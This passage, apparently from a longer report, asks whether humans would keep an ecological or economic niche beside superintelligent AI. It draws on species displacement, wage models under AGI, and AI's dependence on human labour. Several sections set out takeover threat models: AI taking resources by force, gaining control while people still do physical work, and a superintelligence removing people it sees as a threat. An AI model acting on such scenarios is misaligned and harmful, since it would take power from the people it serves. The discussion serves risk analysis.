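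This evidence counts against Moravec's "almost never", but most of these introductions are at most a few centuries old, and exclusion by a competitor can take much longer. Some native plants may already be heading for extinction. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (2018) modelled how that could happen. Weaker natives often survive by reaching empty ground before stronger ones do, but an invader can remove that advantage if it has left its natural enemies behind and people keep bringing in more of it. In the model, such an invader can eventually eliminate similar natives locally. The natives' numbers shift gradually beforehand, and the losses are most likely where the environment is also changing in other ways.

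Competitors can also displace species from small areas quickly. On Mauritius, a giant gecko from Madagascar settled near several smaller native geckos. *Ecological Effects of the Invasive Giant Madagascar Day Gecko* (2014) reports that, according to residents, the natives disappeared from their neighbourhoods in less than 12 years. The natives lost part of their range, but the mechanism is uncertain because the large gecko drives smaller ones away from nectar and tree sap and may also eat them.

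### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a closer precedent, because they and modern humans were both intelligent and lived in much the same way. They had been the main human population of Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years when modern humans arrived from Africa. According to *Living on the edge* (2019), the most widely accepted explanation of their disappearance is that modern humans had better technical skills and outcompeted them for food, although some prehistorians doubt that the first modern humans in Europe were superior.

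Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, tried to separate the effects of competition on Neanderthals from those of climate. They simulated the climate of three phases between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago, then used the conditions at dated archaeological sites to estimate where else Neanderthals and modern humans could have lived. By the last phase, which was mild and moist, the Neanderthals' range had shrunk to the Mediterranean. Yet when the researchers applied the Neanderthals' earlier climatic limits to that phase, the model predicted a larger potential range than before. Modern humans were spreading at the time, so the researchers attributed the Neanderthals' decline to competition with them.

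This is an inference by elimination. If climate did not shrink the range, something else did, and competition is one of several possibilities. The evidence for the last phase also comes from only five Neanderthal sites. The earlier niche predicted up to four of them, but the probabilities Banks and colleagues report for this test range from 0.06 to 0.14, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

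Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether modern humans needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. In their model, Europe holds a fixed number of bands. At each step, one band dies out at random and a copy of another takes its territory, regardless of either band's species. Occasionally, a band from Africa is also a candidate for the vacant territory.

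If migration runs only into Europe, modern humans always replace the Neanderthals eventually, because more modern humans can arrive after chance eliminates earlier groups, while no Neanderthals remain elsewhere to return. In a Europe of 100 bands, an arriving band has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of gaining a territory. Its descendants then have about a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the whole continent through random drift, so something like 10,000 bands would have to arrive before one succeeded.

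Kolodny and Feldman compared the model with the roughly 12,000 years that the two populations overlapped. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject chance alone as the explanation only if a territory passed from one band to another less than about once in 500 years. Modern humans may still have had an advantage, but their victory is not in itself evidence of one, so the argument from precedent loses a step it depends on.

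The Neanderthals may also have been vulnerable before modern humans arrived. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled small populations that suffered from inbreeding, bad luck and Allee effects, in which individuals reproduce less well when there are few others around. These factors alone might have wiped out the Neanderthals, even if they had matched modern humans in every ability and never competed with them. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) explores another possibility, that small groups of immigrants repeatedly interbred with the Neanderthals and absorbed them. Many living people carry some Neanderthal DNA as a result of interbreeding, but humans could not pass on their DNA by having children with machines.

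The Neanderthals lost their entire range and had disappeared as a separate population by about 38,000 years ago or slightly earlier. This took perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 years across Europe and the Levant, and a few thousand in western Europe. Nobody has settled how it happened.

### Great apes and other neighbours of humans

Humans have displaced gorillas and the other great apes mostly without competing with them for food. People clear forest for farms, timber and mines. They also hunt apes and infect them with diseases. Orangutans once lived as far north as southern China and now survive in the wild only on Borneo and Sumatra. Their range shrank over tens of thousands of years, and a changing climate probably contributed. Much of the recent loss of ape habitat has happened within a single human lifetime.

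Humans have so far only partly displaced the other great apes. All the living species are endangered, but none has lost its whole range. Most gorillas still feed themselves in forests that people have not cleared. The roughly one thousand mountain gorillas also find their own food, but they would probably lose their land if people stopped protecting it. They live in two small areas of central Africa where rangers guard them and vets treat their injuries, and their numbers have grown since the 1980s. The same stronger competitor has therefore left different groups of gorillas in different positions.

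Many other large mammals fared worse. The forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* points out that waves of extinction followed the arrival of humans in Australia, the Americas and elsewhere. It attributes much of this to competition, but hunting explains the loss of large, slow-breeding animals at least as well, and researchers still argue over how much climate contributed. These species died out entirely, and quickly by geological standards. The post cites two exceptions as grounds for hope. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost comparatively few of them. But those animals had a very long time to adapt, whereas AI improves within months. Dogs prospered as partners to humans, but they live largely at their owners' discretion.

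*Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* (2023), an opinion article in Scientific American, gives the more encouraging example of bacteria, which did not disappear when animals and plants evolved. Some carried on as before and others moved into the guts of animals. The article suggests that people might likewise keep a niche, because they need oxygen and organic food and machines do not. But people are more like the animals they wiped out than like bacteria, which are tiny, breed in hours and live almost anywhere. People need a great deal of land and take decades to raise a new generation.

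### How far precedent reaches

Moravec's premise is false as a general law, because many species have kept part of their range after meeting stronger competitors. His own example does not support it either. Still, a species can lose everything to a more capable one that does not want to destroy it, as many island birds did when people brought rats ashore. Anyone who thinks an AI would have to be malicious to replace humans everywhere needs to explain why these cases do not apply.

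The cases also suggest that how a newcomer harms a native species matters more than how much more capable it is. Losses are more often total when the newcomer eats the native species or destroys its habitat, and more often partial when the two only compete. A superintelligence would have no reason to eat people, but it might well destroy their habitat by covering farmland with solar panels or altering the climate. The good survival record of native plants on islands is reassuring only if AI, like introduced plants there, would mainly compete with the natives rather than destroy their habitat.

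How often stronger competitors eliminate other species is much harder to estimate from these examples. Dramatic replacements get into textbooks, while pairs of species that quietly divided a habitat attract less notice. Biologists have also tended to blame an extinction on whichever rival was present afterwards, as they did with the sparassodonts. Both biases make competition look deadlier than it is. But most invasions are recent, and the slowest exclusions have not finished, which makes competition look less deadly.

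The evidence on intelligence in particular amounts to roughly one observation, because Neanderthals, great apes and extinct large mammals all lost out to the same species, *Homo sapiens*. The evidence may also be biased, since we belong to the species that won. If other intelligent lineages died out because intelligence did them little good, they would have left few fossils and no written records. We therefore cannot infer from this one case how often greater intelligence leads to dominance, or whether a different kind of winner would have left its rivals more room.

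The earlier losers also did not build their own competitors. Gorillas had no say in what humans would want, and Neanderthals could not have delayed the migration from Africa until they were ready for it. People can still influence the goals of AI systems and how fast those systems spread. But humans needed thousands of years to displace the Neanderthals, and machines that can copy themselves and redesign their own bodies might need far less. The earlier cases don't show which of these differences matters more.

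## Whether people would keep a place in the economy

Unlike gorillas, which have nothing to sell to the people who clear their forests, humans could offer a superintelligence their work and land. They might therefore keep an economic niche even if they lost every direct contest with it. That depends partly on how much human work machines can do and partly on whether people could live on what the remaining work pays.

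### Many kinds of ability

The writer Kevin Kelly doubts that machines could take every role. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), he argues that intelligence consists of many separate abilities and that minds can't all be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also thinks that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would lose to a specialist at each task. He expects machines to surpass people in many respects, but writes that "no one entity will do all we do better".

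If Kelly is right that no single mind could fill every role, people might keep the roles that machines were bad at. But an employer does not need one machine that can do everything. Kelly himself points out that machines as a class already beat people at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine can match everything an average person does. A crane can take a docker's job even if it cannot thread a needle. A superintelligence might likewise be a large population of specialists that together could fill every role.

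*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, adds that even when a skill has many parts, one performer can be better at all of them. Every centre fielder in major league baseball, for example, runs, throws and hits far better than the reply's author. A superintelligence by definition has this kind of lead over people in virtually all cognitive domains. Kelly's argument therefore gives little reason to think people would be protected from a superintelligence, though it might be a reason to doubt that anyone will build one.

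Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a more careful version of the many-abilities view. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and poor in others, and sometimes to make errors in its strongest subjects that few people would make. They also warn that such errors do not show that a system lacks outstanding general ability. People might keep some work checking machines for these errors, but only while they could do it more cheaply than another machine could.

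CITP expects machines to overtake people in one ability after another, not all at once. Workers could do well in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that large productivity gains in some fields could benefit workers if other fields still depended on human labour. When machines make some goods very cheap, buyers have more to spend on everything else, which can raise pay wherever people are still needed.

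### Comparative advantage

A stronger argument is that people would still have paid work even if AI were better than them at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817.

Suppose that in one day an AI can make 1,000 machine parts or write 100 reports, while a person can make 16 parts or write 8 reports. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 10 parts for every report it writes, while the person gives up only 2. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in reports, and both sides gain if the AI buys reports from the person at any price between 2 and 10 parts each.

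The price would probably be close to 10 parts if many AIs competed to buy reports and still had to write most of them. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) notes that when a very large economy trades with a small one, the large one produces both goods and its own costs set the price. A person who writes 8 reports a day can therefore earn up to 80 parts. She lives well if the food, land and energy she needs to live cost 15 parts.

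Now suppose that the AI becomes ten times as productive at both goods:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parts the AI gives up per report | 10 | 10 |
| Parts the person gives up per report | 2 | 2 |
| Most the person can earn in a day | 80 | 80 |
| Her subsistence cost for a day | 15 | up to 150 |

She trades with the AI on the same terms as before, but her living costs have risen because machines can now make more with the land and energy she lives on. If they could once have made 15 parts a day with those resources, she had to pay about 15 parts a day to outbid them. Now they can make 150, so she would need almost 19 parts per report to survive. No AI would pay more than 10, so she starves even though she still has a comparative advantage.

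The outcome would be different if the AI had improved unevenly. If it had become ten times better at making parts but no better at writing reports, it would give up 100 parts for each report it wrote, and she could earn up to 800. She would also survive if the AI had no use for farmland, because her food would then stay cheap.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that comparative advantage shows that both parties gain from specializing and trading, but sets no lower limit on what either of them earns. Barnett adds that there is always a job for someone who will work for almost nothing. Even that may not hold, because explaining a task to a person and checking the result could cost an AI more than the work was worth.

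### The case of horses

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates Ricardo's law with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns, one of which is more productive at both. Trade reduces the labour needed to produce what they want from 26 hours to 25 in one country and from 50 to 45 in the other. Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but objects that it relies on the assumption that each country's workers continue to exist. Horses can also have a comparative advantage, but an owner does not always profit from buying a horse enough hay to live on. He uses this point to argue that a superintelligence would not spare the sunlight people need.

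The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, after lorries and tractors had taken over most of their work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that horses never lost their comparative advantage. But they did lose most of their economic value, because the engine reduced the amount of other goods their labour could be exchanged for.

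The American horse population grew for decades alongside the railways, partly because goods still had to travel between the station and the customer. An observer in 1890 could have concluded that machines create work for horses. People have two centuries of similar evidence about their own wages. Technology created jobs while human labour was the bottleneck, but the economist Anton Korinek warns in his talk *The economics of transformative AI* that no economic law requires it to do so.

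The horse analogy is weaker on what happens after the work is gone. Horses owned nothing and their owners decided how many to breed, whereas people own land and shares and can vote for pensions. The analogy shows how a population can lose the niche it gets from labour, but we can learn little from it about people who have another income. Most horses left in rich countries are kept because people enjoy riding or racing them, so their survival depends on what their owners want.

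### Wages on the way to full automation

The example of the reports assumed an AI that could already do everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages before that point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs for each. An automation frontier moves up this ranking. Either machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do the tasks above it. Output requires all the tasks, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can add to output.

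Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, and let $K$ and $L$ be the amounts of capital and labour, in units that are equally productive at an automated task. Labour is scarcer than capital, and earns more per unit, as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1 - \Phi}.$$

With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, labour keeps this advantage until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, but wages start to fall earlier. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, pay rises steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, and soon afterwards it drops by about 85 percent. During most of the fall, people still have more than a tenth of the tasks to themselves, but too many workers are competing for them. This is a problem for Kelly's view, because people could keep some tasks that no machine can do and still see their pay collapse.

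Wages in the long run depend on whether there is a limit to the complexity of human tasks. There may be one, because the brain has finite capacity. If so, automation eventually passes it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit and enough hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever, as long as investment keeps pace with automation.

Korinek and Suh simulate both possibilities. When machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages grow with it. When machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover around the ninth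 year, once the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

A fixed resource makes the outlook for workers much worse. In a version of their model, Korinek and Suh add minerals that are in fixed supply and earn a tenth of all income. Even with an endless supply of tasks that only people can do, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25. The minerals limit how much useful capital the economy can build, so automation eventually outpaces investment.

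After the collapse, a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital, but none of these simulations includes a price of food, so that wage could be above or below subsistence cost. Average wages also don't show how pay differs between workers. When Korinek and Suh let skills vary, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while automation devalues most people's labour. A few people might then have a secure economic niche that could not support the rest.

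### What a worker would be worth

Restrepo's model assumes that AGI already exists and that computing power grows without limit. A person's work then has value because it saves computing power that could do something else. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcasters Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the model as a formal version of the idea that an AGI might find it worthwhile to trade even with creatures as weak as ants.

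Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, whereas crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. Machines eventually enter every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but only because it pays too little to justify using computers for it.

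In the long run a worker earns at most

$$w = A \times C,$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing power that would replace the worker and $A$ is what a unit of computing power can produce elsewhere. This is the same ceiling as in the example, where the person's 8 reports saved the AI 80 parts. Labour's share of total income is at most

$$\frac{H}{Q + H},$$

where $H$ is the computing power that would replace everyone's work and $Q$ is the computing power the economy has. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a human brain, which would make $H$ at most about $10^{28}$ for eight billion people. If $Q$ reached $10^{54}$, an estimate he cites for the distant future, labour's share would be around $10^{-26}$.

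Workers with a share that small need not be poor. Restrepo proves that total wages in his model of an AGI economy are at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much in total. But the proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs farmland and electricity, its workers would have to bid against the owners of machines for them.

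Restrepo acknowledges this gap and offers two replies. The first is that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. The second is that even if it did not, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That rise would protect people who own enough of those resources, but a landless worker could starve despite it.

In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find the benefit to workers "much less assured". They note that his results require AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. They also question his comparison of full automation with an economy that has none, because today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose some of that benefit.

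### Scarce land and the floor under wages

Barnett shows what a fixed supply of land does to pay. Let output be

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1,$$

where $A$ is technology, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital and $W$ is land. AGI can replace any worker, so $L$ counts machines and people together. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output. If labour and capital both grow $n$-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage changes by a factor of $n^{-c}$. With $c = 0.1$, an economy with a thousand times as much labour and capital pays about half the old wage.

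Better technology could easily make up for a loss of that size, and Barnett thinks wages may rise for many years after AGI arrives. He does not expect the rise to last, because technology must eventually reach physical limits. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply output per worker by about $10^{129}$ in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

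Before the Industrial Revolution, wages also tended towards subsistence, but they could not stay below it because workers died, labour became scarcer and pay recovered. AGI would remove that floor. If people starved because machines did the same work for less, machines would take their place, so labour would not become scarcer and pay would not recover. The lowest sustainable wage would then be the cost of running a machine, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person.

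Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years of his writing, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Physical limits on technology don't justify the 20-year estimate, since technology could improve for centuries before reaching them. The near-term risk depends instead on whether people can add AGIs much faster than factories, roads and railways. If so, the economy would fill up with workers who had nothing to work with. Barnett considers this plausible, but notes that AGIs could also speed up construction and research.

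### People and machines as two populations

Korinek has also modelled the economy much as an ecologist would. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), people and machines both supply labour and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes his comparison: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". Korinek uses the model to identify a frontier, the set of efficient combinations of human and machine numbers that an economy could sustain indefinitely.

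In the simplest version, a fixed resource such as land earns a share $\alpha$ of output. A person does $A_h$ units of work and needs $s_h$ units of output to live, and a machine does $A_m$ and needs $s_m$. Starting from an economy with only people, adding machines allows more people to live if

$$(1 - \alpha)\frac{A_m}{s_m} > \frac{A_h}{s_h}.$$

Below this threshold, a machine's upkeep exceeds what it adds to output, so each machine displaces some people. Above it, machines produce more than they use and can support people with the surplus. In the competition equations, crossing the threshold changes the effect of a few machines on human numbers from negative to positive.

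Suppose, with invented numbers, that land earns half of output and that a machine does four times as much work as a person for the same upkeep. If the land could support 6 billion people without machines, then with them it could support either 8 billion people and 4 billion machines, or 24 billion machines and no people. The technology is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on who receives the income from the land.

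In the economy with 8 billion people, the human population has grown by a third even though wages have fallen to only a quarter of what it costs to live. People survive because they own all the land and collect the rent, while the machines receive only their upkeep.

Korinek then assumes that machine productivity keeps rising. The value of human labour and the number of people both tend to zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that machines never gain any property beyond what their upkeep requires. The second is that machines have no use for the resources that go into food and other human necessities, which would give people a refuge like the crustacean's brackish water. The third is that human labour remains essential to something machines need.

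The first condition would be hard to maintain. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) suggests that machines could accumulate resources under existing property rights if they were more productive or more patient than people. They could also use superior intelligence to extract income, or take resources by force. Korinek lists guaranteed subsistence incomes and property reserved for humans as possible policies. Like the taxes on robots that Moravec imagined, these policies would work only while people could enforce them.

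People's role as customers would not protect their place in the economy either. In Korinek's model, an economy can run with machines producing for other machines, contrary to the common objection that machines need human buyers. However, the model treats machines as a population that seeks to grow. Machines would behave more like ordinary capital if they remained tools and human owners decided how many to build.

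### Living on property

If wages cannot support people, they might still be able to live on what they own. In the example of the reports, someone who owned the land and energy she lived on would not have to pay 150 parts for them. If she owned twice as much, she could live on half and rent out the rest for 150 parts a day, so a price rise that left tenants starving would make her richer.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to benefit in this way. They run a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including minimum pensions of more than 5,700 dollars a month. They argue that after full automation, all of humanity could be in the position of Qatari citizens, with trillions of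 machines as the workforce. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could pay everyone more than 150,000 dollars a year from the age of 18.

Barnett and colleagues expect governments to share the wealth because governments have done so before. Public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10 percent of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. But this happened while governments depended on the work and taxes of the people they supported, and people may have less political influence once that dependence ends. Barnett and colleagues concede that people who own almost nothing might starve. They call the risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but most people live in other countries.

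The comparison with Qatar is also imperfect because Qatar can send its migrant workers home, and the migrants cannot redesign themselves to become more capable than the state. Human owners would have to keep their claims on a workforce that outnumbered them a thousand to one and outperformed them at almost everything. If they could no longer enforce those claims, niche displacement would become global replacement, as it would if an AI paid dividends only by choice. In the earlier article, Barnett acknowledges that people could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

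### Work that people want from people

Some jobs may last because customers want a human to do them. Korinek's paper on economic policy lists eight reasons why demand for human labour could outlive AGI and describes four as temporary: machines take time to build and install; some skills, such as restoring antique clocks, can be learned only through practice, so a robot would need training; customers may distrust machines at first; and the law reserves certain roles, such as judge, for people.

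The other four are more fundamental. A patient may want a therapist who has felt grief. Many religions require a human to perform their rites. People may also have to judge whether AI behaves in line with human values. Football fans may not care how well robots play, and Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that athletes' struggle is part of what spectators pay for. In Korinek and Suh's model, enough "nostalgic jobs" of this kind can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

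Restrepo is less sure that customers would insist on a human. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks who would still choose a human one. Korinek also expects demand for human workers to weaken as AI's advantage in quality grows.

Even if people strongly preferred human work, the jobs this created could only spread income among them. The jobs could not replace the claim on land and energy that the income comes from. The customers who want a human priest or footballer are human too. If they own land or shares, their spending can support many others who own nothing. If nobody has an income from outside this group, people can pay one another for sermons and football matches but cannot buy food from an economy that has no demand for either.

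### Reading the early signs

In 2018 Korinek saw several trends that would fit a growing machine population. The prices of what AI companies needed most, such as programmers and land in Silicon Valley, were rising, and labour's share of income was falling. According to the Darden School of Business, technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms that year. These trends are weak evidence on their own, since trade, market power and housing policy could also help explain them. Expensive programmers were also a sign that AI was increasing demand for some human work.

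Labour's share of income is a poor guide to whether people are losing their economic niche. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60 percent to 1 percent, total pay would still rise by two-thirds. The share could also hold steady while rents and food prices rose beyond what many workers earned. A better indicator would be the pay of the poorest workers relative to the price of the food, land and energy they need, along with whether demand from data centres and other machines was pushing that price up.

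Which parts of a job AI takes over also matters. Thompson and colleagues cite research showing that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job. An accountant who no longer has to add up columns can spend more time on difficult cases, but if AI takes over the difficult cases instead, the accountant has to compete with everyone who can do the remaining work.

People can keep a role after a machine becomes able to perform it, if employing them is cheaper. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2024 estimate that, for some tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A superintelligence that could design and build its own cheaper hardware might shorten that delay considerably.

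## Whether machines would keep needing people

Wages and rents would matter less if machines could not run without people, and at present they can't. People dig the ore, staff the chip factories and repair the power lines. If everyone died tonight, the data centres would eventually shut down. Some writers conclude that a superintelligence would have to keep people alive for its own survival.

### The argument from dependence

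In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to be kind to people, because people look after the animals they need, and machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors.

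Butler thought this protection would last only until machines developed "reproductive organs" of their own. Machines already helped to make other machines, and people had good reason to encourage this because better machines served their interests. The same letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

*Past Visions of Artificial Futures* traces how later writers developed the idea. By 1872, when he published the novel *Erewhon*, Butler had come to fear that machines were living on people as parasites. He also saw that machines could reproduce collectively, so none had to copy itself alone. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but they lack the secret formula for their living material. When they revolt and surround the building, the people inside have only that formula to bargain with.

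The best-known modern version is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema magazine by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They name three ways one species can end another: it can compete for the same resources, hunt the other species, or alter the climate or habitat until the other cannot survive. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI's energy and chips, so it does not compete with them for these. It cannot physically hunt anyone, though it could kill many people if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the climate depends on how much computing infrastructure people choose to build.

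Richards and colleagues therefore expect mutualism. They write that people are as fundamental to AI as oxygen-producing plants are to people, and that a superintelligence would presumably recognize this and try to preserve humanity. The one exception they allow is that a superintelligence might decide people were unnecessary if machines ran the whole supply chain, from mines and shipping to chip factories and internet cables. They think automation on that scale is unlikely for the foreseeable future because robotics advances much more slowly than AI software, and they expect people to have a chance to intervene at every major step towards it.

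Most of this is right about present-day AI. AI Impacts similarly argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself, because the power grid has many parts that break and the processors that run AI last only about five to seven years. The claim about competition is weaker, since a supplier can also be a rival. For example, people who build a data centre for an AI may still have to bid against that AI for electricity.

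People cannot live without plants, but they have cleared vast forests and filled much of the land with the few species they find most useful. An AI that needed people might likewise need only some of them, and it might not need to leave them in charge. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks.

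The number of people AI needs therefore matters. In their debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes every major decision and workers with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, about 1 percent of humanity at most. Those workers also need farmers, doctors and teachers, so the full number could be several times higher and still be a small minority.

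### A machine economy without people

Cotra considers an AI population self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, robots and power plants it already had to build more. A machine economy that could sustain itself this way would remove the protection people have while machines need them.

Machines would need an enormous range of skills to do without people. To avoid shutting down, they would have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and one another. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them. Over longer periods, they would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

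The test covers what machines are doing as well as what they could do. An AI might be able to run a power station, but if people still ran them all, their deaths could leave it in serious trouble. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between ability and use to last long. She thinks AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate their own work, and that regulation and physical bottlenecks would delay them by no more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. If she is right, people would still have the chances to intervene that Richards and colleagues count on, but those best placed to use them would have strong reasons not to.

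Planned Obsolescence also divides the approach to full automation into stages. Until now, removing people from any major sector would always have cut its output by 100 percent. Without farmers, even the best combine harvester would sit idle. A sector reaches what Cotra calls adequacy when machines can first produce anything at all in it by themselves. At parity, losing the machines would slow the sector more than losing the people would. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, because their help would be worth less than their food and the trouble of working with them.

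Applied to the production of AI, these stages distinguish two reasons a superintelligence might keep people alive. Before adequacy, it would need them to survive. Between adequacy and supremacy, it could survive without people but would produce less, so it would still have a reason to keep useful workers. After supremacy, it would no longer have that reason. However, a patient superintelligence might accept years of lower output if it saw people as a threat, so their economic value might not protect them even well before supremacy.

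Once machines could do nearly all skilled physical work, their numbers might grow quickly. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that this has not happened already because a shortage of human labour eventually limited output, however many machines people accumulated. It also suggests that, before robots are ready, AI could speed up the transition by designing them and managing the human workers who build them.

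Machines depend on people's money as well as their labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help pay for automation. If automation cuts pay too fast, those savings shrink and automation can undermine its own funding. "Breakaway" comes when automation generates enough resources to pay for its own expansion. Until then, even a highly automated economy could still rely on workers' savings. But this reliance protects people only during the transition, and an AI that could seize resources would not need their savings.

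Dependence could also fade gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) imagines machines building an industry in space. They would import complex parts such as chips from Earth while using local material for bulk construction, then make more of the parts themselves. People might keep a monopoly on the hardest components for a long time, much like the besieged owners of the formula in *R.U.R.*

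### How near that economy is

Richards and colleagues wrote that robotics was developing far more slowly than AI. That still looks true of ordinary factory robots. The number in use rose by 9 percent in 2025, to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate it would double about every eight years.

The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, though estimates differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese firms alone shipped over 30,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. A second Chinese industry body put China's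 shipments above 40,000. Every estimate that includes a growth rate shows shipments at least nearly quadrupling in a year.

It is harder to establish what the robots do. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that humanoids have moved beyond small trials into routine use. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026), published a day later, describes manufacturers putting them to work on trial factory lines. The industry has an interest in the claim of routine use, and shipments alone cannot show whether a robot does useful work.

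A shortage of robots may not be the main obstacle to machines doing without people. If manufacturers shipped 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would have made 100 million by the end of 2036. If output quadrupled every year, they would pass that total in 2032. Growth from such a small base rarely continues for so long, but a small robot population today does not rule out a very large one within a decade or so.

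Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not by early 2036. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance in the next 20 and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Much of their disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mostly their intelligence, in which case progress in AI would carry over to robots. Lee thinks their hardware is also a problem, because human hands have a fine sense of touch and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow isn't worth buying.

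Lee's experience with simpler machines makes him cautious. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots working well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown, but the robots are still not everywhere, though he knows of no major breakthrough they needed. He expects most factories to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with cheap specialized machines and hire a person for the rest. People would then remain necessary in many places, such as a mine in Chile.

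Machines might also need people for knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover it by trial and error. A superintelligence would be unusually good at that. It might not even need humanoid robots if it invented small self-replicating machines modelled on living cells, which people would not detect by counting robots.

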